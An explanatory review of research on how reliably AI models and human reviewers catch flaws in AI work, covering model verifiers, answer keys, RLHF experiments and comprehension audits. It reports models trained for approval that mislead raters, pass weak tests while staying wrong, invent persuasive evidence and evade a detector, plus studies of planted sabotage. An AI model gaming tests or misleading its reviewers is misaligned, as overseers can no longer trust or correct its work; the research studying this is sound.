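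A verifier that has nothing to check an answer against must rely on what it learned in training. Davidson and colleagues studied how dependable this is by training eight open models on reworded statements of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and testing them during training.

The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. With more training, most could do both. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the original facts before they lost the ability to recognise them. The researchers also taught the models a new answer to replace an old one. The models then gave the new answer when asked an open question, but as verifiers they accepted both.

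GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could recognise and produce the best-known facts, recognise but not produce some lesser-known ones, and do neither for the most obscure. A model may therefore be useful for checking facts that it can recognise but couldn't produce itself. It will add little on obscure facts, though, and may approve outdated answers.

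Developers also have models write the answer keys and software tests used to check other models. This requires more than judging one answer at a time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models short lists of words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged whether a single word fitted the rule or listed every word that did. The score, where 1 was perfect, combined the share of the right words that a model found with the share of its chosen words that were right. In one model family, the score for judging rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, while the score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48.

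The models had to answer immediately in these experiments. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap between its judging and its listing almost vanished, but reasoning didn't help it write better software tests. Without reasoning, models that were fairly good at judging programs wrote tests that only 19–42% of correct programs passed, often because the models had invented requirements.

Omissions were the most common errors and the hardest to notice. Models reviewing an answer key spotted wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question an answer that is on the page, but has to write the list again to find one that is missing. Someone checking whether an AI system's safety report had left out a failed test would face the same difficulty.

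### References from outside

Chen and colleagues dealt with bad software tests by throwing out any set of tests that failed a program already known to be correct. The remaining tests wrongly failed at most about 5% of correct programs, down from 58–92%, but only 5–39% of the test sets were left.

An outside reference can also help a model of modest ability judge accurately. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, to grade AI-written proofs of research results in computer science. The model compared each proof with the published one and agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were flawed. The researchers had tuned its instructions for this task and didn't report how it did without the published proofs, so its accuracy may not be due to the reference alone.

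Zhu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Rewriting a model's explanations in a different style or adding statements of confidence didn't help raters catch its errors. On factual questions, adding information from an outside fact-check did. Together with Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, this fairly strongly supports the prediction that references help weaker checkers. References don't help with new research, because no published proof exists for it.

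A second model can partly take the place of a reference, because it makes somewhat different mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them who had written the answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Paparas and colleagues ran the same proof-writing system on two Gemini models, which proved 54% and 55% of 300 results. They then had the second model criticise the first one's proofs and used its verdicts to choose between the two models' proofs. This raised the share proved to 71%, compared with the 72.3% that perfect choices would have given.

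The benefit of using a panel of models is less clear. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that only 16–21% of the errors made by three leading models overlapped. But *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine frontier models shared so many errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Suppose each model misses 20% of flawed proofs, and a company accepts a proof only if all nine approve it. About one flawed proof in two million would get through if the models' errors were independent, but one in 25 would if the nine were equivalent to two independent models.

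## How well do people catch flaws in AI work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, may teach it which mistakes they overlook as well as which answers they want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now well out of date. They trained each model to win approval, then had people judge its work from before and after the training.

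In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. None of the readers or students knew which version of the model had produced the work, and they earned more money for accurate verdicts.

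Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed. The catch rates in the table cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and an undecided verdict counts as a catch. The story task has two rows because Wen and colleagues tried two automatic judges as stand-ins for human raters during training.

| Task and judge used in training | Wrong work caught, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
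|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judge built for this task | 59% → 35% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, general-purpose judge | 53% → 30% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 70% → 52% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The programming task shows how this can happen without intent to deceive. In a pilot, students had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a puzzle. Obviously wrong programs earned nothing, but programs that failed only on unusual inputs earned as much as correct ones, so training on this reward removes only the obvious errors.

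Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made the students rely even more on tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop.

On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being right.

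### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious faults in the story task. The training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples, as judged by GPT-4o, no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge received none of the story. Neither the model nor the judge could usually tell which answer was right, so the model could raise its score only by sounding persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

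They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the judge the full story. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and it no longer gained approval while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of rising approval and falling accuracy didn't return. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human readers.

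So the story results are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. They may still be relevant to work that raters can't judge, where the judge would normally have no access to the truth even without a bug. The programming result is somewhat stronger, because the automatic judge ran real tests. But the software cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the puzzles, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

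These results moderately support the prediction that checks do worse against generators that adapt. The drop from 70% to 52% in programming came from training the model on a crude imitation of the students' habits, without showing it the tests they wrote. The smaller drop that Zhu and colleagues found, with small models as the raters, also supports the prediction.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It recognised flawed programs nearly perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained for approval.

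### Experts who know the AI can be wrong

Wen's checkers had little time and weren't specialists. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video alone. Then they saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

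The researchers warned participants that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them, but didn't disclose that they had altered some of the scores by at least two points. The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors, all of which a viewer could check from the video.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If 5% of the AI's scores were wrong in ordinary use, only about one in five of the experts' objections would be justified at these rates.

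Some of the misses may have had causes other than inattention. The experts often disagreed about the videos, and an expert whose own score happened to be close to a planted error had little reason to object to it. Still, they missed more than half of the errors after doing the task themselves, which reviewers of AI work seldom have time to do.

The experts changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. They were right to keep good ratings when the AI was wrong, but they also made little use of its correct scores. Even so, on the scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of this improvement may have come from scoring the same videos twice, since no comparison group rescored them without the AI. The person who set the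 reference scores had also read the AI's comments, and when Dong and colleagues used only the experts' own ratings as the reference, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

The AI's best catch was in a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, though one had commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. Once the AI pointed out the mistake, anyone could confirm it in a textbook. Leike hoped AI assistants would help people in this way.

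These results are consistent with the prediction that reviewers who aren't looking for faults will miss most of them, but they don't test it directly, because all the experts had a general warning. The warning evidently wasn't enough, as with the markers at Reading who knew that students might use AI. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that people with AI assistance fully identified 17% of the problems planted in AI safety research, while the best model identified about 32%.

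### When the AI knows more than the checker

Neither Wen's nor Dong's experiment had the capability gap that makes oversight hard, because Wen's readers could have answered the story questions reliably with enough time and Dong's AI was about as accurate as a typical expert. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) created such a gap by asking 192 people about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking with GPT-3.5. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It had the wrong answer to exactly one of each person's four questions.

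People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, while the AI was right 75% of the time. They caught 38% of the AI's errors, giving the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers. Tossing a coin would have caught more of the errors but rejected half of the right answers.

In 20 of the 72 catches, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Looking for contradictions is sensible, but it won't work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

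Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. They moved less towards the AI's own answer than the others did, and were right more often when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison for cases where the AI was wrong, so that result needs repeating. It fits older research in which considering the opposite view reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

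A second experiment gave people more time and let them consult outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The list didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to be useful.

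| What people could use | People without the AI | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation with the AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| About 20 minutes of web research | 73% | 75% | 74% |

Researching online made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of the AI's claims raised people's confidence in its conclusion. An answer can draw the wrong conclusion from true facts, so confirming the facts one by one can mislead people.

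The 73% in the table comes from only ten people, who did the research without seeing the AI's answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw it. With so few people this may be luck, but it is a reason to test whether reviewers do better if they form their own view first. Dong's experts formed theirs first, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether it helped.

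These results are less hopeful than Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. A likely explanation is that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This works well while people know things the model doesn't, but its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

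### When AI reviewers help

The best recent evidence on code comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each to the change that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that change without telling them it contained a bug. In open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went into the project, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The bugs found afterwards had escaped whatever review the change received, so an AI reviewer could have caught many of them earlier.

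These figures count a bug as found if one of the agent's five most important comments identified it. They don't show how many of the other comments were worth reading. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder for AI too. On private code from a large company, detection rates fell by as much as 25.5 percentage points, partly because more of the bugs depended on information outside the code change. Some agents also trusted misleading descriptions of what the code did.

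Using a capable AI reviewer doesn't automatically make someone a better reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews changed where expert developers looked. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Similarly, in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a list of things to check was no better than people's own judgement.

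AI reviewers have been more useful where people could confirm their findings. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools pointed out. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, still thought people had to filter and assess the tools' reports.

Confirming a finding can be hard, though. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had examined the code behind a paper. One wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a fault that could invalidate the paper's main data. Another said they hadn't read all the code, so they couldn't be sure the AI was right. A third checked an AI's criticism with Claude Code, another AI tool,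 which may have the same blind spots.

### Will the remaining errors be the ones reviewers miss?

Bowkis and colleagues expect training on approval to make AI's research errors harder to spot than human ones. They limit this argument to what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These include deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another, but not writing a proof that Lean can check.

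The evidence on training supports that limit. Chandna and colleagues' model became more accurate once it and its judge could see the story. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. So the danger comes from raters who can't tell good work from bad, and giving raters better information should reduce it.

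A second objection is that human researchers also write to please reviewers, and whole fields have been wrong for decades. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that training optimises an AI's work for approval more strongly than a career optimises a person's, a difference nobody has measured. They also concede that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. Their claim is about what happens as agents take on work that is harder to verify, so today's catch rates can't refute it, but it is also unproven.

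One possible remedy is to divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this removes the difficulty, because somebody still has to decide how much each experiment matters and how far the results depend on shared assumptions. Dividing the judgement could still help if the smaller ones were easier.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

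Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the people who approve AI work as well as the work itself. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering at an AI company, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The staff have to explain, without an AI's help, what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what the results mean.

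Different people can answer different questions, but at least one person must understand each important part. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until its staff have fixed the gap in their understanding. Repeated failures can suspend a whole unit's right to release its work.

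Bodkin and colleagues' data on open-source projects suggest why this might be needed. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes, some of which may also have been AI-written. Reviewers therefore seem to have been writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

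A company wouldn't need to audit everything. If a share *p* of its projects would fail, and auditors choose *n* of them at random, then:

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 25% of a company's projects should fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of at least one failure. If only 5% should fail, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognised it only half the time, the company at 25% would need 35 audits instead of 17.

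The proposal has the weaknesses of oral exams in universities. Staff could cram, so Bodkin and colleagues want short notice and questions about what people understood when they approved the work. Nervous people may do badly, so the audits would carry no personal penalties. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access, and competition could push companies to weaken the standard. Appointing auditors independently and adding legal requirements would help with both problems, but no AI company has yet piloted the proposal.

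Some researchers would rather rely on AI reviewers and give up on people understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. This is a fair point, but nobody has shown that comprehension audits catch errors either. A team can know exactly how its safety test works and still misinterpret a good score.
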